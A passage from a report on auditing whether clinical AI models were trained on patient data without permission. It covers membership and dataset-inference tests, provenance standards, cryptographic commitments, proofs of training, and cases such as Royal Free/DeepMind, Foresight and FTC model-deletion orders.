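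### Public datasets, single answers and later training

Dataset inference can't show how a developer got the data, which is often the main uncertainty with a public dataset such as MIMIC-CXR. Thousands of researchers may hold copies, and the owner may have licensed the data to the developer or to the company that supplied the developer's base model.

Researchers also publish new labels, question sets and summaries based on public datasets, and a developer may train on those without using the original. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented alternative, because so many web pages mention it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with news stories, tests detected with an AUROC of 0.98 whether a model had learned from some version of a story, but this did not show which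 version. An auditor should therefore report that the model learned from the dataset *or from something derived from it*.

A comparison set is also harder to find for a public dataset, because the official test portion is usually public too. If the developer trained on both portions, the model's results on them will not differ, and the test will fail to detect that the dataset was used. Owners can avoid this by withholding some patients from every release. They could also put a different random mark in each recipient's copy, so that a positive test would show whose copy the developer had used.

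Many clinical products return an answer, such as "fracture" or "no fracture," without a probability. The alteration score that Maini and colleagues used still works on these products, because the auditor only has to notice when the answer changes, but it takes many queries. Szyller and colleagues cite up to 30,000 queries for 100 records, so testing 1,210 records in each group could take about 726,000. A vendor that charges per scan or limits daily use could make this impossible. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) proposes planted marks for models that return only labels, but says that earlier such methods often made the model less useful.

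A developer who expects a test can try to defeat it. Szyller and colleagues hid the use of a stolen dataset by training the model to resist small changes to its inputs, which lowered its accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. Few vendors of diagnostic software could accept that loss. Further training on other data can also unintentionally weaken the signal that tests measure, so an inconclusive result on a heavily adapted product is weak evidence that its developer did not use the data.

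### What a hospital has to do before it shares data

Most of the preparation costs little at the time of sharing, but a hospital cannot do it properly afterwards.

- Draw the held-out group at random, by patient, so that all of one person's records are on the same side. The held-out group can be smaller than the shared one. If the hospital shares ten times as many patients as it keeps back, about 670 held-out patients are enough in the example above, provided the developer used everything. If the developer used only a quarter of the shared records, the hospital needs about 10,700.
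- Prepare both groups in the same way, with the same extraction, de-identification and cleaning. Otherwise the processing itself creates a mismatch.
- Keep the held-out records away from everyone, including other research partners and public registries, and store the list of patients so that nobody can change it later. The hospital could lodge the list with a third party or publish a cryptographic commitment to it (a short code that fixes its content). The developer then can't claim that the hospital picked its comparison group after seeing the results.
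- Draw any marks at random, and keep a note of the alternatives that the draw could have produced.
- Secure the right to test in the contract. The hospital needs the model's scores as well as its answers, and a place to run the test where the vendor can't see the records. Sending held-out records to the vendor discloses more patient data, and the vendor could train on them, which would make them useless for the next test.
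- Settle the score, the cut-off and the number of tests in advance. A hospital that tests 50 products at a false positive rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of accusing at least one innocent developer.

A hospital with 400 patients who have a rare disease can't withhold enough of their records to run a useful test, and the researchers who receive the data need every patient. Unless the hospital can plant a safe mark in the data, it will have to rely on the developer's own records of what the model was trained on.

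## Can training be recorded so that its data sources can be verified?

A developer's records of what went into a model are more convincing if nobody can change them later without being detected. Several cryptographic methods can ensure this, but they don't help a developer who never knew where its data came from, and for many public medical datasets that information has already been lost.

### How public datasets lose their history

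The ISIC archive is a public collection of skin images that researchers use to train software to recognise melanoma. In *Copycats* (2024), Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues counted the copies that were on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two websites where anyone can upload data, in May 2024. The original takes up 38 gigabytes, while Kaggle alone held 640 related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added outlines of the lesions. Several popular versions, with around 13,000 downloads, lacked a source or a licence. ISIC releases some of its images for non-commercial use only, and a company that downloads an unlabelled copy can't tell from the files whether this restriction applies.

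The team also found a copy of MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from Boston, on Hugging Face with no documentation. The official release comes with the usual ban on sharing, according to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), but a developer who finds the Hugging Face copy may never learn of the ban.

Copying can also add false information. An index of datasets listed DRIVE, a set of retinal photographs, under a licence that allows commercial use, but DRIVE's creators told Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues that they had never specified one. A Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" contained scans of hearts, probably because two unrelated collections share the abbreviation.

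Merging datasets makes their sources harder to verify. In 2020, researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 on chest images combined public collections and released the results under new names. One such collection included the same data twice because one of its sources already contained another. One team tested its software on data it believed came from outside, but that data included its own training images. At least 16 early studies used X-rays of children aged one to five as a comparison group, often without mentioning their age, so the software may have learned to tell children from adults. *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication* (2021) notes that some popular collections consisted of pictures taken from journal articles, without the original scan files.

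Tables of patient data can also lack a record of their origin. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that don't document when, where, how or why the data were collected. The researchers found 125 published studies of prediction models built on these datasets, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models.

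Some datasets used to train clinical models may not describe real patients. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the data contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unlikely for hospital data. Papers that used the same stroke file attributed it to different sources, including clinics in Bangladesh and the health records of the consultancy McKinsey. When the researchers investigating the data challenged one paper, its author cited 25 others that had used the data. Kaggle said it relies on users to report where data came from, and that synthetic datasets are not meant as evidence for medical decisions. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the papers, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where the investigation began.

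Each published paper makes the data look more respectable to the next author. A developer could cite a dozen peer-reviewed articles in support of its training data even if all of them trace back to one anonymous upload. Dominy, in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, describes another Kaggle collection, made up of unverified pictures of children taken from websites about autism. More than 90 papers had used it by December 2025. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 60 of 169 AI studies on kidney disease relied on the same 400 patients, from either the original dataset or a direct copy.

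Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues think commercial clinical products are unlikely to rely on public data alone, since companies can buy better-documented data. That is probably true of large vendors, but the three models in clinical use show that models trained on data of unknown origin do reach patients. Nobody knows how often this happens, though Gibson told The Medical Republic, in *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, that the team is now trying to count the affected models.

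### Documents that software can read

The simplest remedy is a standard questionnaire. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which a dataset's makers record why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The makers also record whether the people in the data consented and whether they can withdraw. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024, 18 for people who document health datasets and 11 for people who use them. The recommendations focus mainly on which patients are missing.

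Questionnaires work only if people fill them in. On Kaggle and Hugging Face, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found many empty fields and some provenance entries as vague as "uses internet sources." PhysioNet does better because its editors check each submission and can send it back. Problems that emerge after release also need to be recorded, and Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) has built a public catalogue that links medical imaging datasets to later research about them.

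Clinical trials have stricter rules under the ALCOA+ principles, which require each entry in a trial's records to be made at the time and to be traceable to the person who made it. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these principles with others and points out that ALCOA+ covers single records and has nothing specific to AI. China's rules come closer to covering AI, because companies that register an AI device there must meet a dataset standard with 17 quality characteristics.

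To stop a training program from loading the wrong file, the permission has to be stored with the data in a format that software, not just people, can check. PROV, a standard that the web standards body W3C adopted in 2013, describes the history of data using entities (such as a scan), activities (such as de-identification) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Fixed terms connect them, such as one entity "was derived from" another, or an activity "used" an entity. By following these links, a program can trace a training file back to the hospital's original.

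FHIR, a format that hospitals use to exchange records, has a Provenance resource based on the same ideas. Its Consent resource records what a patient has permitted or refused, for which purposes and for how long. Genetics researchers use the Data Use Ontology, a list of short codes in which HMB means health, medical or biomedical research and NCU means non-commercial use only.

An entry for one invented X-ray could combine all of these:

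| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Chest X-ray 7F3K-02, de-identified copy |
| Derived from | Original X-ray in the hospital's archive |
| Generated by | De-identification run 118, software version 4.2, 3 March 2026 |
| Responsible | Hospital research data office |
| Patient code | 7F3K (the hospital holds the key) |
| Permission | Data use agreement 2026-041, signed 12 February 2026 |
| Permitted use | HMB, NCU |
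| Expires | 31 December 2028 |
| Opt-out list last checked | 1 March 2026 |
| Hash of the image file | 9c1e…47ab |

A training program can read this entry and reject the X-ray if the project is commercial or the agreement has expired. An auditor can also see that the hospital checked its opt-out list two days before it prepared the file, so anyone who opted out on 2 March is still in the dataset.

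The codes cover only the distinctions their writers thought of. Geneticists wrote the Data Use Ontology for sharing genomes, so a hospital that wants to allow training but forbid publication of the model's weights has to add its own term. The entry is also easy to lose, because people who convert medical images for machine learning often keep only the pictures and the labels.

Researchers have barely tested such records for clinical AI. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, designed a machine-readable provenance record, but they tried it on 1,000 synthetic patients and used it to look for gender bias.

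### Committing to a list of records

A developer could still edit its records after a complaint, because staff with privileged access can alter ordinary log files (*Blockchain-Enabled Trust and Compliance for Clinical AI*, 2026). A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the content of the whole dataset in one short code.

The code comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A developer could hash the whole dataset at once, but it would then have to show all the records to prove anything about one of them. A hash tree avoids that. With four records, A to D, it works like this:

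1. Hash each record to get a, b, c and d.
2. Hash a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q.
3. Hash p and q together to get the root, and publish it.

To prove that C is on the list, the developer gives the auditor C, d and p. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and checks that the result equals the published root. The auditor never sees A, B or D.

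Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. Stibbe and colleagues trained their model on the histories of 228,508 patients, which is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144), so proving that one history is on the list takes 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes. The developer should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the content of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

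If the developer sorts the list by patient code, it can also prove that a record is absent. Suppose patient 7F3K opted out. The developer shows that 7F3H is at position 90,211 and 7F3M is at position 90,212, so 7F3K can't be between them. This takes two proofs, or about 1,150 bytes. A dishonest developer could still put 7F3K out of order at the end of the list, so the auditor has to check the order of all the codes once, which doesn't require seeing any medical data.

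The proof covers only the code that the auditor asks about. A patient treated at two hospitals has two codes, and a developer could hide a record by assigning it a new code that the hospital doesn't know. Hospitals could make hiding records harder by digitally signing each one before sharing it, so that auditors can reject any list with unsigned records.

Building the tree takes almost no computation. But the commitment fixes only a list of records and doesn't prove which records the model was trained on. A developer could commit to 228,508 permitted records, train on those and 50,000 others, and still answer every question about the list truthfully.

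### Re-running parts of the training

Choi and colleagues proposed training transcripts as one way to connect a model to its training data. They want an honest developer to nearly always pass the check, and a developer that reports any dataset other than the one it used to nearly always fail, however much computing power it can realistically spend on the deception. They describe their methods as heuristics that do not yet meet this standard.

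When the verifier re-runs a stretch of training, the result never matches the developer's exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The verifier therefore compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's own result. A small error means that the stretch is believable.

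Because re-running training takes a lot of compute, Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less and covers every stretch of the run. A language model does unusually well on a text just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure this advantage as the model's average error on held-out texts minus its error on that text. If the transcript is accurate, the number should jump at the checkpoint right after the stretch in which the developer reports using the text. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and in models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 70-million-parameter one.

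The same test gives an upper bound on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the jump size that 10% of held-out texts fall below. Few texts the model has just trained on should fall below it. If 3% of the listed texts do, the developer skipped at most about 0.03 / 0.10 = 30% of them.

This catches a developer who lists records it did not use. A patient who opted out worries instead that the developer used a record it did not list, and the verifier can't measure a jump for a record it doesn't have. A hospital could give the verifier its opted-out records to test against every checkpoint. The temporary jump should be easier to detect than the faint trace in a finished model, although nobody seems to have tried this on clinical data.

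Otherwise, the verifier has to find the hidden records by re-running stretches of training. If the developer hid forbidden records in ten of 1,000 stretches, a verifier who re-runs 20 at random has only about an 18% chance of picking any of the ten. Even then, the re-run may miss the hidden records, because a handful of them may have moved the weights by less than the hardware noise. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it is very likely to get away with it, so an 18% risk may be enough to deter a company with a valuable product. But re-running 20 stretches can't prove that any one patient's record was absent.

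A developer can also try to invent the whole transcript. It can claim to have started from random weights when it chose weights already close to the finished model, or construct batches of data that push the weights where it wants them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A hash tree suits this scheme because the developer can publish the root before an outside party draws the seed.

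### Trusted hardware

Some processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The chip can issue an attestation, a report containing the program's hash and signed with a key built into the chip. If the training program also hashes the records as it reads them and the weights when it finishes, one signed report can link the root of the records' hash tree to a particular model. The auditor does not need to see the records or the weights. The sealed mode slows training somewhat, mainly when data moves between chips, but it can handle far larger models than mathematical proofs can.

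The developer usually owns the chip, which weakens this method. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. With a stolen signing key, a developer could sign a false report about its own training run. The method is therefore much more convincing if the machine belongs to a cloud company or a hospital with no stake in the result.

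### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, which comes close to what a hospital would want. The developer commits to its dataset and its weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the committed dataset and weights, and receive each answer with a proof that it is correct. A hospital could ask how many records have a code on its opt-out list. A proven answer of zero would support the exclusion claim without anyone outside the company seeing a record.

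The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. Kaizen, a 2024 system that the survey also covers, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. At that rate, one pass through 228,508 records would take about 14,300 steps and five months. Stibbe and colleagues trained their model, which is a different type and about five times as large, in four days. The finished proof, however, is under two megabytes and takes a fraction of a second to check.

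Developers can reduce the computation needed by proving only the fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point, because some fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on and leave the large base model fixed. The developer can also combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate. The base model's training data remains unproven, but this matters less for a clinical product because patient records are most likely to enter a language model during fine-tuning.

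Another way to save money is to prove only that a committed model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose. The cost of such a proof doesn't depend on how long training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) provides such proofs for language models. An accepted proof shows, for example, that a model with the committed weights has a certain error on a certain set of texts. Although the method is called a proof of training, the proof gives no evidence about which data produced the weights, so an auditor offered a "proof of training" should first find out what it proves.

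A proven score could still help with dataset inference. If the auditor chose the hospital's shared and held-out records as the texts to score, it would not need the weights to get error figures that the developer could not falsify. But the developer would have to see the held-out records to compute the scores, and could train on them later.

| Method | What it shows about the training data | Who sees the records | Scale and cost |
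|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | What is on the developer's list | Nobody, apart from any record the developer discloses | Any size, almost free |
| Transcript with partial re-runs | That the list roughly matches the training | The verifier | Tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters; from 1.3% extra computation |
| Trusted hardware | Which records the program read | Nobody outside the sealed area | Large models, with some slowdown |
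| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Which records produced the weights | Nobody | 15 minutes a step at 10 million parameters (2024) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Nothing directly | The developer sees the auditor's texts | Language models; cost doesn't grow with the length of training |

With any of these methods, the auditor also has to check that the product on sale uses the same weights as the audited model. If the hospital has its own copy of the model, it can compare hashes of the weights. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the hospital would need a proof that each answer came from those weights. Systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT can generate these proofs, but doing so takes extra computation.

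### Keeping the data in one place

All of these methods assume that the developer has a copy of the data. In a secure processing environment it doesn't, because approved users work on the records inside a system that somebody else runs. Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework for judging whether the project, people, data, setting and outputs are each safe. Felix Ritchie of the University of the West of England helped to develop it, and according to Dominy, Australia has written it into law.

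A committee normally approves the project and the people before anyone gets access. In the European Health Data Space, a public access body will do this when it grants a permit. The operator then removes unnecessary detail from the data, gives each user a personal login and logs who used the environment and what they did there. The European regulation requires these logs, and the operator must keep them for as long as an audit of the processing needs them, and access logs for at least a year. Hospitals may use a diagnostic product for ten years, so an operator that deletes its access logs after the minimum period could leave a later auditor with very little evidence.

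OpenSAFELY gives researchers access to English GP records. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and the public can see a log of every run. An outsider can therefore find out, without asking permission, which project used the data, when, and with what code.

The operator's logs can support a claim that a model learned only from the logged records better than the developer's own logs can, because the operator controls which files enter. That claim fails if the developer brought in a base model trained on data unknown to the operator, or trained the model further after taking it out.

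The UK Biobank leak showed why operators need to check what users take out, but a trained model is much harder to check than a table of results. Staff can read a table in a few minutes and notice a cell that describes only two patients, whereas nobody can read the 50 million numbers (about 200 megabytes) in a model like that of Stibbe and colleagues. Some models contain patient records outright. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by looking up similar patients in a stored copy of its training data, so users should never be allowed to take one out.

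For other types of model, the British research project GRAIMATTER recommended in 2022 that staff run simulated attacks, including membership inference, before release. As with the tests that the EDPB wants authorities to consider, passing shows resistance only to the attacks tried. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. During training, the program limits how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about that record. This usually lowers accuracy, especially for rare conditions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs that a developer limited each record's effect and added the noise it declared. Alternatively, the model can stay inside and answer queries from there, though that is awkward for a hospital that needs a sepsis alert to work when the network is down.

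Good release checks also make it harder for statistical tests to identify which records a model learned from, so the operator's logs may be the only evidence. The operator should keep those logs for at least as long as the product is in use.

### What a blockchain adds

Many proposals for clinical AI put provenance records on a blockchain, a log shared by several organisations. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so a change to an old entry is obvious. The organisations follow a set rule for accepting new entries. Sensible designs keep patient data off the chain and store only hashes. *Blockchain-Enabled Trust and Compliance for Clinical AI* proposes this design for consent policies, access events and descriptions of each processing run.

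Its tests covered nine simulated scenarios with about 43,000 predictions, and the system scored 0.93 on a quality index that the researchers devised themselves. But the log ran on a single machine, so the tests did not involve separate organisations having to reach agreement, which is the main reason to use a blockchain. The researchers leave collusion between participants and stolen keys to future work. The tests measured what happens when a hospital uses a model, so they have little bearing on training.

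A shared log prevents one administrator from backdating or deleting entries. A developer can get most of that protection by sending the root of its hash tree to a regulator or publishing it in a newspaper. Certificate Transparency, which web browsers already rely on, uses public logs built from hash trees without a blockchain. The case for a blockchain is stronger when several hospitals want a joint log and none of them trusts another to run it. Even then, *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* favors systems restricted to known members, because public blockchains can be too slow for clinical use.

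A log cannot prove that its entries were true when they were made. Putting a hash of the Kaggle stroke data on a blockchain would not make the data more trustworthy. Permanence can also be a problem, because a hash linked to one patient may count as personal data in Europe, and nobody can remove it if the patient asks. Recording a single root hash for the whole dataset largely avoids this problem.

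### Was the consent valid?

A hashed and signed consent form shows that the form existed on a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show whether the patient read it, knew that "research" might include a company's product, or felt able to refuse a doctor whose help they needed.

Often there is no consent form, as in the Polish case that Bujek describes. The photographs showed children aged about 3 to 17 and had circulated for roughly 30 years. A parent's consent to photographs for treatment would not have covered their use in textbooks, and the child had no say. The man in the pictures found them partly because he worked in medicine and knew where to look, and most patients would never have found out.

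Bujek recommends that hospitals record consent to treatment separately from consent to publication, keep the evidence for the long term, and have it checked again before each new use. The same would work for AI training. A hospital could store the exact version of the consent form and its information sheet, and link every record it shares to both. An ethics board or a court could then judge whether the wording covered a commercial model. Only the patient can say whether they understood that wording, and many patients will have died before anyone asks.

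## How has unauthorised use been found, and what happens to the model afterwards?

Provenance records help only if someone has a reason to examine them. In the disputes that have become public, that reason has usually come from a newspaper, a group of doctors or a patient.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, signed an agreement with an affiliate of DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the agreement let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records that identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys are suddenly failing.

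The trust relied on direct care, the principle that staff may share a record with whoever is helping to treat the patient. But DeepMind was still testing the app, and many of the people in the data were no longer patients at the hospital.

The magazine *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer in April 2016, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated. In July 2017 it ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the test, as Wired-GOV's *Royal Free* (2017) reports.

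The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices but did not fine it. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* doubts that a fine was possible, because the ICO would have had to show that the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The undertaking let Streams keep using the data. IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* reports that an independent review, whose members DeepMind had appointed, cleared the company, finding that it had only processed data on the trust's behalf.

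A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim go ahead, because the judges could not assume that every person in the group had a viable case.

The best-known British dispute about patient data and AI, over DeepMind's Streams app, involved no trained model to test or delete. Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to blood test results, and DeepMind said it had not used AI on the records.

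### Ascension and Google

In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was receiving the records of millions of patients from Ascension, a Catholic hospital group operating in 21 US states. The records included names, dates of birth, diagnoses and laboratory results. The newspaper reported that at least 150 Google employees could see some of them, and that nobody had told the patients or their doctors. A few days later an anonymous member of the project explained in the *Guardian* why they had raised the alarm.

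Google and Ascension replied that the project complied with HIPAA. Google was Ascension's business associate, and the companies said their contract barred Google from combining the records with its consumer data or using them for anything except services to Ascension. HHS opened an inquiry but has not announced a penalty. The work continued, and Ascension's clinicians later tried Care Studio, a Google tool for searching patient records.

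The companies' defence may well have been right. HIPAA doesn't require a hospital to tell patients about each vendor, and the limits on Google were in a contract that neither patients nor most doctors could read.

### NHS England's Foresight model

Foresight is a clinical foundation model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions and diagnoses, between November 2018 and December 2023.

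GPs had supplied some of the records for COVID-19 research. In May 2025 the organisations behind the model announced it in a press release. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, the GPs' professional body) said it had not known that anyone was training an AI model on the data. The RCGP backed the committee's request that NHS England pause the work and refer itself to the ICO (RCGP, 2025).

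NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. NHS England told reporters that a data sharing agreement with a research consortium covered the work, and that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the agreement, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) record that the consortium may not start new projects under that agreement.

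The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO in July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) points out that the GPs' advisory group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, while work on Foresight began in 2023. NHS England and the campaigners could therefore both be right, since the GPs may have reviewed the agreement without being asked about the model.

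medConfidential makes further allegations:

- The consortium approved its own projects, more than 100 of which never went through NHS England's independent advisers.
- When those advisers looked at the projects still waiting to start, they declined to support most of them.
- NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out, because pandemic research was exempt. If Foresight was not pandemic research, that exemption would not cover it.

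The ICO had not ruled on any of this when the group published its complaint. In mid-July 2025 NHS England still described the project as paused. Its *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) show that its advisers heard the next update in a confidential session.

The disagreement is about whether permission for COVID-19 research extended to a model that predicts illness in general. A statistical test on the model would not help settle this, because nobody disputes which records the researchers used. The pause was easy to enforce because the model had never left the secure environment.

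### Recorded consultations

Many US hospitals now use ambient scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In November 2026 a mother, identified as Jane Doe, sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over its use of Abridge's scribe. Her complaint alleges that nobody told the family that the tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room," according to WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026).

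She also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly ask parents about this. One of the visits was for mental health care. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that she wants damages and an order barring the hospital from using the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, describes its technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant, and won't discuss the details of a pending case.

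No court has ruled on the claims, and accounts differ on some facts. According to the complaint, the hospital had adopted the tool in all its clinics by May 2025, but local television reported around that time that roughly a quarter of its clinicians were using it. Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status. WHIO reports only that the family filed a class action, and judges normally take months to decide whether to allow one.

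Other patients have brought similar cases. In a suit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, a patient alleges that his record contained a note of his consent to the recording although nobody had asked him (Medical Daily, *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits*, 2026). If that is true, an auditor who checked only the consent field would have passed the visit. Plaintiffs in a Pittsburgh case involving Abridge and the Allegheny Health Network argue that using AI scribes breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, 2026).

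A canary or a membership test might help to show whether Abridge trained on the recordings. But patients may be unable to get the evidence they would need. A Washington judge has ruled that they have no right to the audio, which the court treated like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association (*Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). In a lawsuit, Abridge's contract with the hospital and its internal logs would settle the matter more directly than either test.

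### Weill Cornell Medicine

On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, announced that people it did not name had put patients' radiology data into AI tools without the patients' permission and against its privacy policies. It had learned of this on 6 September. The data included medical record numbers, image numbers, dates, doctors' names, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not patients' names, addresses or social security numbers (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

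This is an institution's admission about its own conduct, unlike the Dayton claims. Removing the names did not de-identify the data, because record numbers and exact dates are both on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers. Weill Cornell found no sign that outsiders had seen or misused the information. It suspended the research and asked for all the data involved to be deleted. It has not said how it discovered the problem, which tools the people used, or whether any company trained a model on what they entered.

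Johns Hopkins had a similar incident the month before, when a worker put patient data into an AI tool that the institution had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

### Who noticed

| Case | Who brought it to light | What has been established | What happened to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free, 2016–17 | Journalists | The ICO found that the trust broke the law | Streams stayed in use |
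| Ascension, 2019 | Journalists and a member of staff | No public finding of a breach | The project continued |
| Foresight, 2025 | A doctors' committee, after a press release | That GPs' data was used; the permission is disputed | Paused inside the secure environment |
| Dayton Children's, 2026 | A parent's lawsuit | Nothing yet | The court has yet to decide |
| Weill Cornell, 2026 | The institution, which has not said how | Its own admission | Research suspended, deletion requested |

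Journalists exposed two of the five cases, complainants exposed two more, and an institution reported the fifth. No regulator found a case first, although the ICO established the facts in the Royal Free case. The I-MED inquiry in Australia also followed press reports. No technical test on a model uncovered any of these cases.

The tests may still be useful. We only know about misuse that became public, and few people outside a company have had the access, records and suspicion needed to run a test. In most of these cases, the organisations also admitted which data had moved. A test would be more useful against a developer that denies having the records, and that kind of misuse is the least likely to be reported in the press.

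### Orders to delete a model

The most severe remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is to make a company destroy the model itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this several times, beginning in 2019 with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition, which it had switched on by default for most of them, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had used faces from the app to develop technology that it sold to businesses. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete former users' photos, the numerical face data it had made without consent, and the models it had developed from users' photos.

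In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over allegations that its weight-loss app for children, Kurbo, had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms built on it. Later settlements with the school platform Edmodo, the doorbell company Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast had similar terms.

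These orders cover models that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the forbidden data, so the company cannot argue that the share was small. The company proves deletion with a sworn statement. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy its models and confirm this in writing under penalty of perjury, but the order did not require anyone to test the products it sold afterwards.

Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt and did not contest its order, and the other companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the FTC could impose such a remedy on a company that fought it. Doctors did not rely on any of the products. The FTC has little power over non-profit organisations, which run most US hospitals, though it can act against the companies that supply them.

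### Erasure, fines and contracts

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, for example if they withdraw consent or the processing was unlawful. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and must pass the request on to anyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It can refuse if erasure would make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it, the exception a clinical developer is most likely to use.

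The right to erasure clearly covers the training dataset, but it covers the model only if the model contains personal data. An authority can order a developer to erase a model. If a patient asks for this without an authority's backing, the developer will probably say the model is anonymous.

HIPAA has no rule on models. HHS can fine a hospital or vendor up to about $70,000 for a violation and about $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. It usually settles cases in return for a payment and a plan to correct the problem. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, which is one reason the Pittsburgh plaintiffs are relying on a wiretapping law.

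Such lawsuits can fail because the patient can't show any harm. In 2019 a former patient sued the University of Chicago and Google over records that the university had shared for AI research with the dates of care still in them. A federal appeals court threw out the case in 2023 because he had not shown that anyone had identified him or was likely to.

Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a business associate must return or destroy protected health information when its contract ends, if feasible, but the rule doesn't mention models trained on that information, so a vendor can return every record and keep the model's weights. A hospital that wants control over such models should define "derived models" in the contract, including any smaller model the vendor trains to imitate the original, and specify what happens to them if the permission turns out to be invalid or the agreement ends.

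### Retraining, in whole or in part

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The simplest way is to delete those records and retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

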